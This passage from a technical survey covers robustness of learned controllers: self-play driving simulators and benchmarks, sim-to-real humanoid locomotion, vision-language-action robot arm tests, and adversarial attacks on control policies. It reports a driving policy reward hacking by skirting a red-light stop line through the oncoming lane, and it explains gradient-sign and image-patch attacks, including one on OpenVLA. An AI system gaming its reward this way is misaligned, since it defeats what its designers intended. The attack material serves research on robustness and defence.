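Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The simulator stretches, shears and mirrors eight synthetic maps to produce the roads, and the training uses no human driving data.

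Copies of one network would normally all drive alike. Gigaflow makes them differ through reward conditioning. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, stopping at red lights and so on:

$$R^i = \sum_k \alpha^i_k R_k.$$

Each agent $i$ draws its own weights $\alpha^i$ at the start of an episode, and the network receives them as an input alongside the observation $o^i$. The network therefore learns a policy $\pi(a \mid o^i, \alpha^i)$ that covers many driving styles with one set of parameters. An agent with a small collision weight takes more risks, and one with a small weight on facing the wrong way may drive against traffic. No agent observes the others' weights, so it can't know in advance how an approaching driver will behave. Engineers can later choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining.

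Gigaflow also varies the size of the vehicles, their response to throttle and steering, and the timing of the traffic lights, and it removes some of the lights. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake hard at arbitrary moments. Gigaflow includes these agents so that the others learn to cope with them, and the network does not train on their experience.

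The finished controller then drove in three outside simulators without further training. On Val14 with reactive traffic, it scored 93.8, against 92.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings where IDM drivers follow the paths of the recorded cars, the controller collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, or 0.4 per cent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged five to be avoidable and the controller's fault. In most of the others, an IDM car did something such as swerve into the controller's car, or the scenario began with two road users already overlapping. These are the developers' own judgments, but the collision rate is low even if all 187 are counted.

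They also report an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, and compare this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The comparison is weak because every other road user in that test was a copy of the controller with reward weights that put safety first, and the vehicles responded with less noise than in training. The figure measures $J(\pi, \pi)$ for an especially careful $\pi$, so it does not show how the controller performs among road users who drive differently.

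### Eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, kept the controller fixed and changed the traffic. Their test suite, BehaviorBench, contains two sets of 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings. Random1k is a random sample. Interactive1k has the scenarios that rank highest on a measure of crossing paths, near-collisions, dense traffic and similar difficulties. The planner controls one car, and one of eight kinds of driver controls the other vehicles:

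- IDM;
- an RL policy trained by self-play with a simple reward, of the same kind as the RL planner under test;
- SMART, a network that imitates recorded human drivers;
- the recordings themselves;
- aggressive, normal and cautious versions of one reward-conditioned network, and a mixture of the three.

The score for a scenario is

$$(1-C)(1-O)\,G\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centring}}\big),$$

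where $C$, $O$ and $G$ are each 0 or 1 and record an at-fault collision, leaving the road and reaching the goal. A crash, an excursion off the road or an unfinished trip therefore sets the score to zero. The three $S$ terms lie between 0 and 1 and measure how smoothly the car drove and how well it kept to its lane.

The table gives average scores on Interactive1k, scaled to 100. Figures in brackets are the percentage of scenarios that ended in an at-fault collision. "Hybrid" combines the other two planners.

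| Surrounding traffic | RL planner | PDM-Closed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play RL | 59.45 (0.5) | 29.23 (0.9) | 73.98 (0.3) |
| IDM | 45.08 (4.0) | 24.11 (1.7) | 57.10 (0.8) |
| SMART | 47.23 (4.6) | 30.44 (1.0) | 62.90 (2.3) |
| Recordings | 37.07 (21.2) | 20.68 (3.1) | 52.37 (11.5) |
| Aggressive | 46.47 (3.6) | 20.76 (3.4) | 53.21 (1.9) |
| Normal | 42.57 (5.0) | 14.02 (4.4) | 46.98 (2.8) |
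| Cautious | 40.14 (5.1) | 8.42 (6.9) | 39.10 (3.6) |
| Mixture | 42.57 (5.0) | 12.69 (5.8) | 44.88 (2.6) |

The RL planner causes eight times as many collisions among IDM drivers as among drivers like itself. Part of the difference arises because self-play traffic is easier to drive in. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that never trained against other drivers, also collides about half as often there as among IDM drivers. Overfitting probably explains much of the remaining difference.

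The 21.2 per cent figure against recorded traffic probably overstates the problem, because a recorded car cannot brake for a planner that reaches a junction earlier than the human driver did. The RL planner is also assertive. It reaches its goal in 80 per cent of the interactive scenarios with IDM traffic, compared with 25 per cent for PDM-Closed, so it has more chances to collide.

Cautious drivers cause more trouble than aggressive ones for all three planners, so a benchmark that adds only aggressive drivers would not test the harder case. Cautious drivers go slowly, keep large gaps and wait at junctions, which blocks a planner that can't get round them. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and its score falls to 8.42.

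Distelzweig and colleagues trained the RL planner for up to $10^{11}$ agent steps, testing it at intervals, and found that more training did not help it cope with IDM traffic. Its collision rate was near zero against self-play traffic throughout, but stayed about ten times as high against IDM traffic and did not fall steadily. The gap was even wider with a more elaborate reward that included terms for comfort and lane-keeping.

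Earlier tests could easily miss the problem because Val14 requires so little interaction. A planner that follows its lane at one of 15 target speeds and checks each option for collisions comes close to the top score there, and clearly beats several learned planners, including CaRL. Gigaflow's score of 93.8 is therefore good evidence that it handles routine driving competently, but weak evidence that it can negotiate with other drivers. Self-play doesn't guarantee competent routine driving either, since the RL planner from BehaviorBench scored only 67.24 on Val14, with low marks for comfort and time to collision.

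### Rules first, the learned policy second

The hybrid planner in the table uses the RL policy only when the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, has no usable proposal. PDM-Closed scores its 15 proposals over the next four seconds, assuming that all other vehicles keep their speed and direction. If at least one proposal scores above zero, PDM-Closed drives as usual. If every proposal would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the hybrid simulates the RL policy's eight most probable actions for one second each and carries out the one with the highest score.

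The hybrid works well in most traffic. With IDM drivers, it reaches its goal about three times as often as PDM-Closed and causes a fifth as many collisions as the RL planner. The one-second check helps by removing some of the policy's recurring errors before they affect the steering. The hybrid's advantage shrinks in traffic that often gives way, and among cautious drivers it scores slightly below the RL planner. It also relies on the same crude forecast. When Distelzweig and colleagues simulated the RL actions for much longer than a second, scores on the interactive set fell, which they attribute to predicted cars that never respond to the planner.

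### What went wrong in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach in PufferDrive, the open simulator that BehaviorBench also uses. They hope to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a map of the city with 436 km of lanes. They kept reward conditioning and added random variation in tyre grip, steering and acceleration that the network could not observe. Controllers trained without the variation in steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics.

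Even so, the results were much worse than Gigaflow's. On one set of CARLA routes, their two networks had driving scores of 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. In Waymax they collided in 4.3 and 2.2 per cent of scenarios. The network that collided less often, a transformer, was trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving and the other on 630, so the amount of driving was not the only thing that mattered.

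The transformer showed some lawful behaviour. It moved to the correct lane before a turn in 127 of 128 constructed scenarios. It yielded to pedestrians already on a crossing 85 per cent of the time, usually by passing behind them, although no reward term covered this. But it stopped for pedestrians waiting at the kerb only 39 per cent of the time.

The network did not learn the rules of priority at junctions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between two cars driven by copies of the same network, one on a main road and the other on a side road behind a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the line from the network changed the outcome in only one encounter. The two copies evidently used some other cue to settle which car went first. That works only if both cars use the same cue, and a human driver on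 the main road would expect the other car to wait.

The controller's reliance on cooperation also caused deadlocks in CARLA. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one, both cars braked, and then neither did anything to resolve the situation.

Other failures came from the reward. The penalty for running a red light applied when the car crossed a stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. The controller sometimes drove round the line through the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, and it accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. The reward had no term for stop signs because the map did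 not distinguish them from give-way signs.

Reward conditioning worked as intended. Pairs in which both vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but accounted for 8 per cent of collisions. The training traffic therefore included reckless drivers, and the controller still had these problems.

### More varied company

If copies are too alike, one remedy is to add road users that the network doesn't control. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) combined self-play on maps of real cities with default, assertive and cautious IDM drivers, planners like PDM-Closed, crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians. One network scored 94.19 on Val14 and 70.87 on InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes altered to include accident sites, jaywalkers and difficult overtaking. The best earlier planner on InterPlan had scored 63.66, and PDM-Closed had scored 42.

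These are the highest scores in their comparison on both tests, but the network had practised against IDM drivers, which both tests also use. Wu and colleagues also note that InterPlan's situations resemble scenes from the training, and they set the network's reward weights separately for each benchmark. Their results show that practising with the right kinds of road user helps, but are weaker evidence about kinds that the training left out.

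*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled test of variety. Gigaflow in effect models pedestrians as very small cars, with the same equations of motion. SHRED gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate dynamics, goals and rewards, and trains all three together. The resulting driver scored 67.50 on InterPlan. A second driver, trained on the same maps with the same vehicle dynamics and rewards but with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists, scored 54.19. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were 70.14 and 66.65. The gain from learned pedestrians and cyclists is therefore real but modest outside InterPlan's 80 hardest scenes, where a single scenario can change the score by up to 1.25 points.

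RL does not require self-play. CaRL was trained in nuPlan's own traffic and DriveMLP in recorded scenes. Neither can develop conventions that only copies of itself would follow, but Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a planner trained against one traffic model readily learns to exploit that model's regularities.

### Anchoring to human driving

Another approach combines self-play with human data. *SPACeR* (2025) first trains a large model on recorded human driving, then rewards the self-play policy for choosing actions that are likely under this model. The policy therefore earns less reward for following a convention that no human uses, even if that convention works perfectly among copies of the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues pursue the same aim with only a small amount of human data.

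Anchoring makes the driving more humanlike. Wu and colleagues compared several methods on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated road users reproduce the statistics of recorded ones. For vehicles, plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and TerraZero, which uses no human driving data, 0.740. SPACeR's cars stayed closer to the recorded paths, with an average error of 4.1 m, against 6.1 m for TerraZero and 12.7 m for plain self-play. Its pedestrians and cyclists were also more realistic, scoring 0.729 against 0.688. But SPACeR's vehicles collided in 3.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for TerraZero's.

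Simulated agents that behave more like humans may also vary less. Chang and colleagues measured how much an agent's path differs between repeated simulations of the same scene, and found a mean distance of 1.41 m for SPACeR and 5.38 m for SHRED. Less variety is a drawback if the training is meant to prepare a controller for unusual drivers. The three projects share several researchers, so these comparisons aren't independent. The challenge measures resemblance to recordings, so a good score does not establish that a controller can share a road with people who react to it.

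### How far the results conflict

Gigaflow and BehaviorBench both report that collisions are very rare in traffic made up of copies of the controller, but their results differ for IDM traffic. The 4.0 per cent from Interactive1k is a poor comparison because those scenarios were chosen for their difficulty. Random1k is closer to Gigaflow's test in Waymax, as both draw broadly on Waymo's validation recordings. With IDM traffic, the RL planner caused a collision in 1.4 per cent of Random1k scenarios, while Gigaflow had a collision of any kind in 0.4 per cent of its scenarios. The ratio is rough because the IDM drivers follow lane centres in one simulator and recorded paths in the other, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least three times.

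Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning for Gigaflow's better result, but their own figures give this only limited support. When they let a reward-conditioned network drive the test car in its normal style, it caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of interactive scenarios with IDM traffic, only slightly fewer than the unconditioned planner's 4.0 per cent. The two networks also differ in their rewards and available actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning. However, the Tartu controllers also had reward conditioning, and they collided five to ten times as often as Gigaflow in Waymax. Varied reward weights do not seem to be enough without the rest of Gigaflow's method.

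Gigaflow also differs from BehaviorBench in including inattentive and erratic drivers, using a network about ten times as large and training for much longer. BehaviorBench's $10^{11}$ steps of 0.1 seconds equal some 320 years of driving, while Gigaflow's $10^{12}$ steps of 0.3 seconds equal 9,500, about 30 times as much. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that many skills became reliable only in the last tenfold increase in training. The flat collision curve in BehaviorBench is therefore good evidence that plain self-play does not generalise within about 320 years of driving, but it does not rule out that a much longer run with more varied opponents would.

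Removing Gigaflow's ingredients one at a time and testing each version in all eight kinds of traffic would settle much of this. But Gigaflow is closed source, so outside groups cannot simply run its controller through BehaviorBench. Its published tests do not show how it would perform among the cautious drivers that every planner in BehaviorBench had so much trouble with.

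## How do robot controllers degrade when the robot, the camera or the scene changes?

The hardware of robot arms and walking robots changes as motors weaken, loads shift and people knock cameras out of place. A controller trained in a simulator also faces a distribution shift the first time it runs on a real machine.

### From simulator to hardware

RL needs a lot of data, and a robot learning to walk falls often, so researchers usually train walking controllers in a simulator and then copy the network to the robot. The simulator never matches reality exactly. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to motor behaviour and communication delays, and partly to inaccurate models of how feet meet the ground.

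The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which means training in a simulator whose physics, noise and appearance vary at random. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a set of physical parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $p(\xi)$ chosen by the engineers. Training then looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that give the best average result:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[ V_\xi(\pi_\theta) \big],$$

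where $V_\xi(\pi_\theta)$ is the value of the controller in the world with parameters $\xi$. This is robustness in the first of the three senses, average performance under varied conditions. In the version that Cha and colleagues used as a baseline, friction and the mass of each body part varied by up to 40 per cent either way, motor strength by up to 20 per cent, and the centre of mass of each part by up to 3 cm. Commands arrived up to 10 milliseconds late, and random pushes changed the robot's speed by up to 0.5 m/s.

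Training on a wide range of conditions can make a controller too cautious. Suppose the braking car trains on roads where the maximum deceleration varies from 3.5 to 6 m/s², cannot measure the grip in advance, and is penalised heavily for a crash. It does best by braking 57.1 m before every obstacle, so on a dry road it stops 24 m too early. If the engineers extend the range down to 3 m/s², the braking point moves to 66.7 m before the obstacle on every road. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe this as hedging, and cite earlier work in which randomisation reduced accuracy in individual conditions.

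Walking robots can partly avoid the compromise because every step gives some information about the load and the ground. A network with a memory of recent steps can use this information to adjust the robot's gait. But it learns to do so only from conditions that the simulator generated, so it may adjust incorrectly in unfamiliar ones.

### Random torques in place of random parameters

Domain randomisation can vary only what the simulator models. Cha and colleagues show this with the equation of motion for a robot with joint angles $q$:

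$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q) + G(q) + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{motor}}.$$

Here $M$ is the inertia, $C$ collects the forces that arise from the motion itself, $G$ is gravity, and the two $\tau$ terms are the torques from ground contact and from the motors. Changing a parameter, such as the mass of a leg, adds a deviation to some of these terms. Moving the deviations to the right-hand side leaves the original equation plus one extra torque, which depends on the robot's state. Randomising parameters is therefore equivalent to adding torques of a restricted form. If the simulator doesn't model elastic joints, no choice of parameters can produce the torques they cause.

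Their method adds torques of a much more general form:

$$\tau_\phi(s) = \sigma_{\text{lim}} \tanh\big(N_\phi(s)\big),$$

where $N_\phi$ is a small neural network that nobody trains. The simulator draws its weights $\phi$ at random for each episode, so the robot experiences a different but consistent set of faults each time. The limit $\sigma_{\text{lim}}$ is 50 N·m for the joints and 80 N for forces on the body. Half of the simulated robots train without these torques, so that they still learn a normal gait.

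Cha and colleagues compared this with domain randomisation and with an earlier method that injects random forces regardless of the robot's state. All the controllers were for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg.

| Test in simulation | Domain randomisation | Random forces | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-second walks completed, original ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
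| 20-second walks completed, widened ranges | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Speed with springs added to the joints (command: 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Trained copies still walking after 60 s on soft, rough ground with altered feet | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The widened ranges were a mild test, extending the original limits by 10 per cent and varying friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times its normal value. That friction range falls within the 0.6 to 1.4 that Cha and colleagues list for the domain-randomised controller, although they call the test well outside training. The tests with springs and soft ground are more informative because none of the three methods had modelled either. The best controller reached less than half the commanded speed with springs in its joints.

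The baseline may also have been weak. In the spring experiment, the domain-randomised controller averaged only 0.42 m/s before the springs were added, which is hard to reconcile with the tracking error of 0.20 m/s it had in another test at the same command under normal conditions.

The three methods ranked similarly on the real robot. On the laboratory floor, they all tracked commands about equally well. On a gym mat 6 cm thick, the robot fell with every controller trained with domain randomisation, but crossed with some of those trained with random forces and all of those trained with state-dependent torques. Unlike in attacks on walking robots, no adversary chose these disturbances to exploit the controllers' weaknesses.

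### Estimating the force

A controller can also estimate disturbances while the robot walks. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave a Unitree G1 humanoid a disturbance observer, a calculation from classical control theory that infers outside forces without force sensors. The observer uses the motors' torques and the robot's known mass to predict how the robot's momentum should change. Any difference from the measured change must come from something else, such as a hand pulling on the torso or an error in the model of the robot.

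If $\tau_e$ is the true disturbance and $\hat\tau_e$ the estimate, the observer follows

$$\frac{d\hat\tau_e}{dt} = K(\tau_e - \hat\tau_e), \qquad K = 3 \text{ per second}.$$

When a steady pull begins, the estimate reaches 63 per cent of the true value after a third of a second and 95 per cent after one second. A filter that reduces sensor noise delays the estimate further. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the delay. It makes the method better suited to a carried load than to a sudden shove.

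The controller receives the estimate as an extra input. It first learns to walk undisturbed, then trains with outside forces of up to 40 N. Lyu and colleagues compared it with a controller that had the same network and training but no estimate. In simulation, they pulled the torso with up to 60 N, 50% more than the training maximum. The controller with the estimate kept closer to the commanded speed and drifted less, and its advantage was largest under strong pulls. They also tested the real robot with a 4 kg weight in one hand, which was also outside the training range. Without the estimate, the weight pulled the robot towards the loaded side. With the estimate, the robot leaned the other way and walked straighter.

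Han and colleagues give more exact figures for a similar method on a four-legged robot. Their controller, PACE, also subtracts the estimated disturbance directly from the motor torques. They trained it with at most 3 kg of added mass. The table shows the simulated robot's speed error, in m/s, when told to walk at 1 m/s.

| Condition | No explicit estimate | Torque correction only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
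| All motors at 80% strength (edge of the training range) | 0.353 | 0.235 | 0.157 |
| 5 kg load | 0.398 | 0.252 | 0.162 |
| 8 kg load | 0.443 | 0.262 | 0.174 |
| 11 kg load | 0.476 | 0.279 | 0.194 |

Most of the benefit appears at the edge of the training range, where the full method has less than half the error of the controller without an estimate. From there to the 11 kg load, the error grows by 35 per cent without the estimate and by 24 per cent with it. Explicit estimation thus makes walking more accurate overall and slows the degradation somewhat. HIMLOCO, an earlier method that infers conditions from the robot's recent motion, comes much closer to the full method, with an error of 0.246 under the 11 kg load. The physical robot carried 11.5 kg, nearly its own weight. PACE and ADAPT share an author, so they are not fully independent evidence.

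### Robot arms that follow instructions

Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Most of them learn by imitation, first through general pretraining on large datasets and then through fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task (*Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior*, 2026). Some are then trained further with reinforcement learning (RL).

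A common test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best models succeed almost every time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models still succeed when the tasks are changed in seven ways: the layout of objects, the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the amount of image noise. It contains 10,030 altered tasks.

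The table gives success rates in per cent. The first two models are from the original study. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the third, ABot-M0, in *RoboSeed*, and *E0.5* (2026) introduced the fourth. Neither of these last two models was trained on the altered tasks.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | ABot-M0 | E0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard tasks) | 97.1 | 94.2 | 96.75 | 98.90 |
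| Arm's starting position | 37.2 | 6.6 | 60.77 | 83.74 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 65.67 | 84.37 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 79.08 | 85.57 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 83.86 | 88.03 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 90.19 | 90.38 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 94.05 | 95.54 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 94.92 | 98.51 |

In the original study, a new starting position lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 60 percentage points and $\pi_0$'s by 88. By late 2026 the losses were much smaller. ABot-M0 scores 80.03 per cent over all the altered tasks and E0.5 scores 88.78 per cent, but both still do worst when the starting position or camera viewpoint changes.

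Unlike most VLA models, E0.5 predicts the scene's future three-dimensional geometry along with the robot's actions, and its developers call it a world-action model. On a different benchmark, with randomised scenes, a single-backbone version succeeded in 29.39 per cent of trials when it learned to predict future geometry and in 16.58 per cent when it learned only to reconstruct the present scene. This supports the idea that learning geometry helps. E0.5 is still far from robust in general, scoring 55.36 per cent on LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered LIBERO tasks.

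Insensitivity to a change can also mean that a controller is ignoring relevant input. OpenVLA-OFT performed fairly well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues removed the instructions altogether. Success on one group of tasks barely changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero because the arm usually still fetched the original object. The model had learned which movement went with each scene, so it hardly needed the instruction.

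The type of camera also makes a large difference. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist. After the fixed camera was moved, the version with both cameras succeeded in 59.7 per cent of tasks, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8 per cent. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its close-up view stays much the same when the fixed camera is moved.

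### Faults the camera cannot see

A robot can also fail when the scene looks exactly as it did in training. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept the LIBERO tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and how it was set up. Their eleven changes are:

- the fixed camera's direction, position and field of view, and the mounting of the wrist camera;
- the calibration between camera and arm, the strength of the arm's response to commands, the rate at which commands arrive, and noise in the arm's reported position;
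- the location of the robot's base, the height of the table, and wear on the gripper pads.

Each change has five levels of severity. Cui and colleagues ran nine models for 500 episodes per condition. For the eight models they tested on all the tasks, the average success rate fell from 93.2 per cent with normal hardware to 91.4 at the mildest level, 76.7 at the middle level and 50.9 at the most severe.

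The changes in the second group do not affect the image until the arm moves. Cui and colleagues tested whether training on altered images helps with these changes by comparing OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, a model of the same design trained further on the LIBERO-Plus changes. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over the severity levels.

| Hardware change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
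| Fixed camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Fixed camera moved | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Rate of commands | 66.1 | 65.3 |
| Strength of response | 91.0 | 91.1 |

The extra training helped a great deal with changes of camera viewpoint but had almost no effect on faults unrelated to the camera, such as an arm that moves in the wrong direction, because learning to ignore a change of viewpoint doesn't teach a model to handle those faults.

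The form of the commands can help with such faults. Most of these models output small movements, whereas X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach. Under the calibration fault, which rotates every movement by up to 25 degrees, X-VLA still succeeded in 96.8 per cent of episodes. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error. For example, if the hand starts 10 cm from its target and every movement is 25 degrees off, it is 4.3 cm away after the first attempt, 1.9 cm after the second and 0.8 cm after the third. However, X-VLA was among the worst models when the fixed camera moved, with a success rate of 29.5 per cent, so its advantage is specific to this type of fault.

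### When a stronger change does less harm

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 changes at three strengths, with 200 episodes per setting. They found many cases in which success did not fall steadily as a change became more severe, so a few measurements may not show how much a controller can tolerate. The table gives four of the results as success rates in per cent.

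| Model and change | Unchanged | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, motion blur | 97.0 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 92.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, extra objects on the table (1, 3 or 5) | 97.0 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 |

With mild blur, $\pi_{0.5}$ and TBD-VLA look equally robust, but with strong blur one almost always fails while the other performs as well as it did with mild blur. OpenVLA-OFT fails when the instruction contains even one irrelevant clause. Adding objects appears to make the task easier for $\pi_{0.5}$, and the rise from 75.5 to 93 per cent is too large to be chance.

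Part of this pattern may come from the test itself. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell by more than 20 points under very mild changes, including image compression at a quality of 90 out of 100, which is barely visible. Slight changes in brightness, shadow, image noise and joint readings all left it between 74 and 76 per cent. Such different changes are unlikely to do nearly the same damage, so the altered runs probably shared some other disadvantage. *E0.5*, by contrast, reports that the same model succeeded in 96.2 per cent of LIBERO-Plus tasks with altered lighting. The LIBERO-MOR results are therefore more useful for comparing different strengths of the same change than for measuring how far success falls from normal conditions.

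The two hardware studies also found different effects from noise in the arm's reported position. It had no measurable effect in LIBERO-RIG, but in LIBERO-MOR it was among the most harmful changes and cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 11.5 per cent at the highest level. A further experiment by Cui and colleagues may explain the difference, because it showed that the harm can depend on which part of the system uses the faulty position. When they corrupted only the position that the model received, OpenVLA-OFT performed as usual, evidently because it could see where the arm was. When they corrupted the position that the low-level motor controller used, success fell from 96 to 47 per cent with 2 cm of noise.

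All three benchmarks are simulations, and their results may differ from those of physical tests. E0.5's developers also tested both models on a real humanoid, with 30 trials per model in each setting. With unfamiliar objects and arrangements, mean success fell from 76.7 to 46.7 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 100 to 73.3 per cent for E0.5.

### Does RL fine-tuning make these models more robust?

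RL fine-tuning trains the model on its own attempts at the task, usually in simulation. As in driving, researchers hope this will teach it to recover from its mistakes.

A controlled experiment called RL4VLA compared VLA models fine-tuned by imitation with VLA models fine-tuned by RL, testing both inside and outside their training conditions. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the experiment and repeats part of it.

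| Fine-tuning | Success in training conditions | Success outside them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | about 78% | about 55% | 23 points |
| RL | about 94% | about 75% | 19 points |

The repeated RL runs gave results close to the original ones. The model fine-tuned with RL leads the one trained by imitation by 16 points in the training conditions and by 20 in unfamiliar ones, so it loses only 4 points less when conditions change.

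LIBERO-Plus gives a less favourable result for RL fine-tuning, which one of its ten models, RIPT-VLA, had received. Averaged over the seven kinds of change, RIPT-VLA succeeded in 72.0 per cent of tasks, against 72.9 per cent for the imitation-trained OpenVLA-OFT. It scored 36.7 per cent with a new starting position and 58.3 per cent with a new viewpoint, both slightly below OpenVLA-OFT. RL can only teach a model to recover from situations that occur during training, so training with a fixed camera does little to prepare it for a camera that has moved.

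## How can an adversary make a learned controller fail?

An adversary searches for the disturbance that does the most harm to a particular controller. That disturbance can be much smaller than test disturbances such as soft mats, moved cameras and weak motors, which cause failures by chance.

### What the adversary changes, knows and may spend

An adversary can interfere with the control loop at five points:

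- **Observations.** The adversary alters what the controller receives, either in software or by putting something in front of the camera.
- **Actions.** The controller chooses well, but the motors receive a different command. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024), such disturbances lowered the rewards of simulated legged robots, and controllers trained only on recorded data suffered more than those that had practised in the simulator.
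- **Physical forces.** Something pushes the robot's body or feet, and the controller notices only the effects.
- **Commands.** The operator or the navigation software asks for a series of movements, each of them permissible, that together unbalance the robot.
- **Behaviour.** The adversary is another driver or player and affects the controller only through the way it moves.

Attacks also differ in what the adversary knows. A white-box adversary has the network's weights and can calculate how each input affects the output. A black-box adversary lacks the weights and usually designs the attack against a different network, in the hope that it also works on the target. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that an image patch made the VLA model OpenVLA fail in 100 per cent of LIBERO runs when the attacker had the weights, and in 79.3 per cent when the attacker did not.

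The perturbation budget is often a single number $\epsilon$, the maximum change allowed in any one input. It can also limit the area of a patch, the force of a push or how fast a disturbance may vary.

### Changes too small to see

Researchers first found these attacks in networks that label images. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried them on networks that had learned four Atari games by RL. If $x$ is the screen image and $J$ measures how far the network is from choosing its preferred action, the attack adds

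$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises $J$. The formula then changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises $J$.

Changing each pixel's brightness by at most $\epsilon = 0.001$, on a scale from 0 to 1, was often enough to halve the score. Brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004, so the altered picture looks identical to the original when stored in that format. An attack this small would probably need access to the software behind the camera. When the attack on Pong was instead allowed to make large changes to a few pixels, it drew a false ball below the real one. Attacks designed against one network also lowered the scores of others trained on the same game, though by less.

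Such small changes can matter because there are so many pixels. A small perturbation $\eta$ changes a network's output by about $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$, where $w_i$ is the output's sensitivity to input $i$. An adversary that moves each input by $\epsilon$ can choose the directions that make every term positive, which changes the output by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If random noise moves each input up or down by $\epsilon$, the terms partly cancel, and the typical change is only $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If the output is equally sensitive to all $d$ inputs, the adversary's change is $\sqrt d$ times as large as the noise's. The game-playing networks received four images of 84 by 84 pixels, so $d = 28{,}224$ and the ratio is 168.

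### Why a planned sequence does more than noise

Many controllers have far fewer inputs. With 20 inputs the same ratio is only 4.5, but an adversary can also make its disturbances add up over time. Suppose a disturbance can shift a car sideways by 1 cm at each decision and the controller makes no corrections. After 100 decisions, shifts in random directions typically put the car 10 cm off its line, while shifts in the same direction put it 1 m off. Corrections reduce both figures, but an adversary that observes the car can wait for a moment when a correction would come too late.

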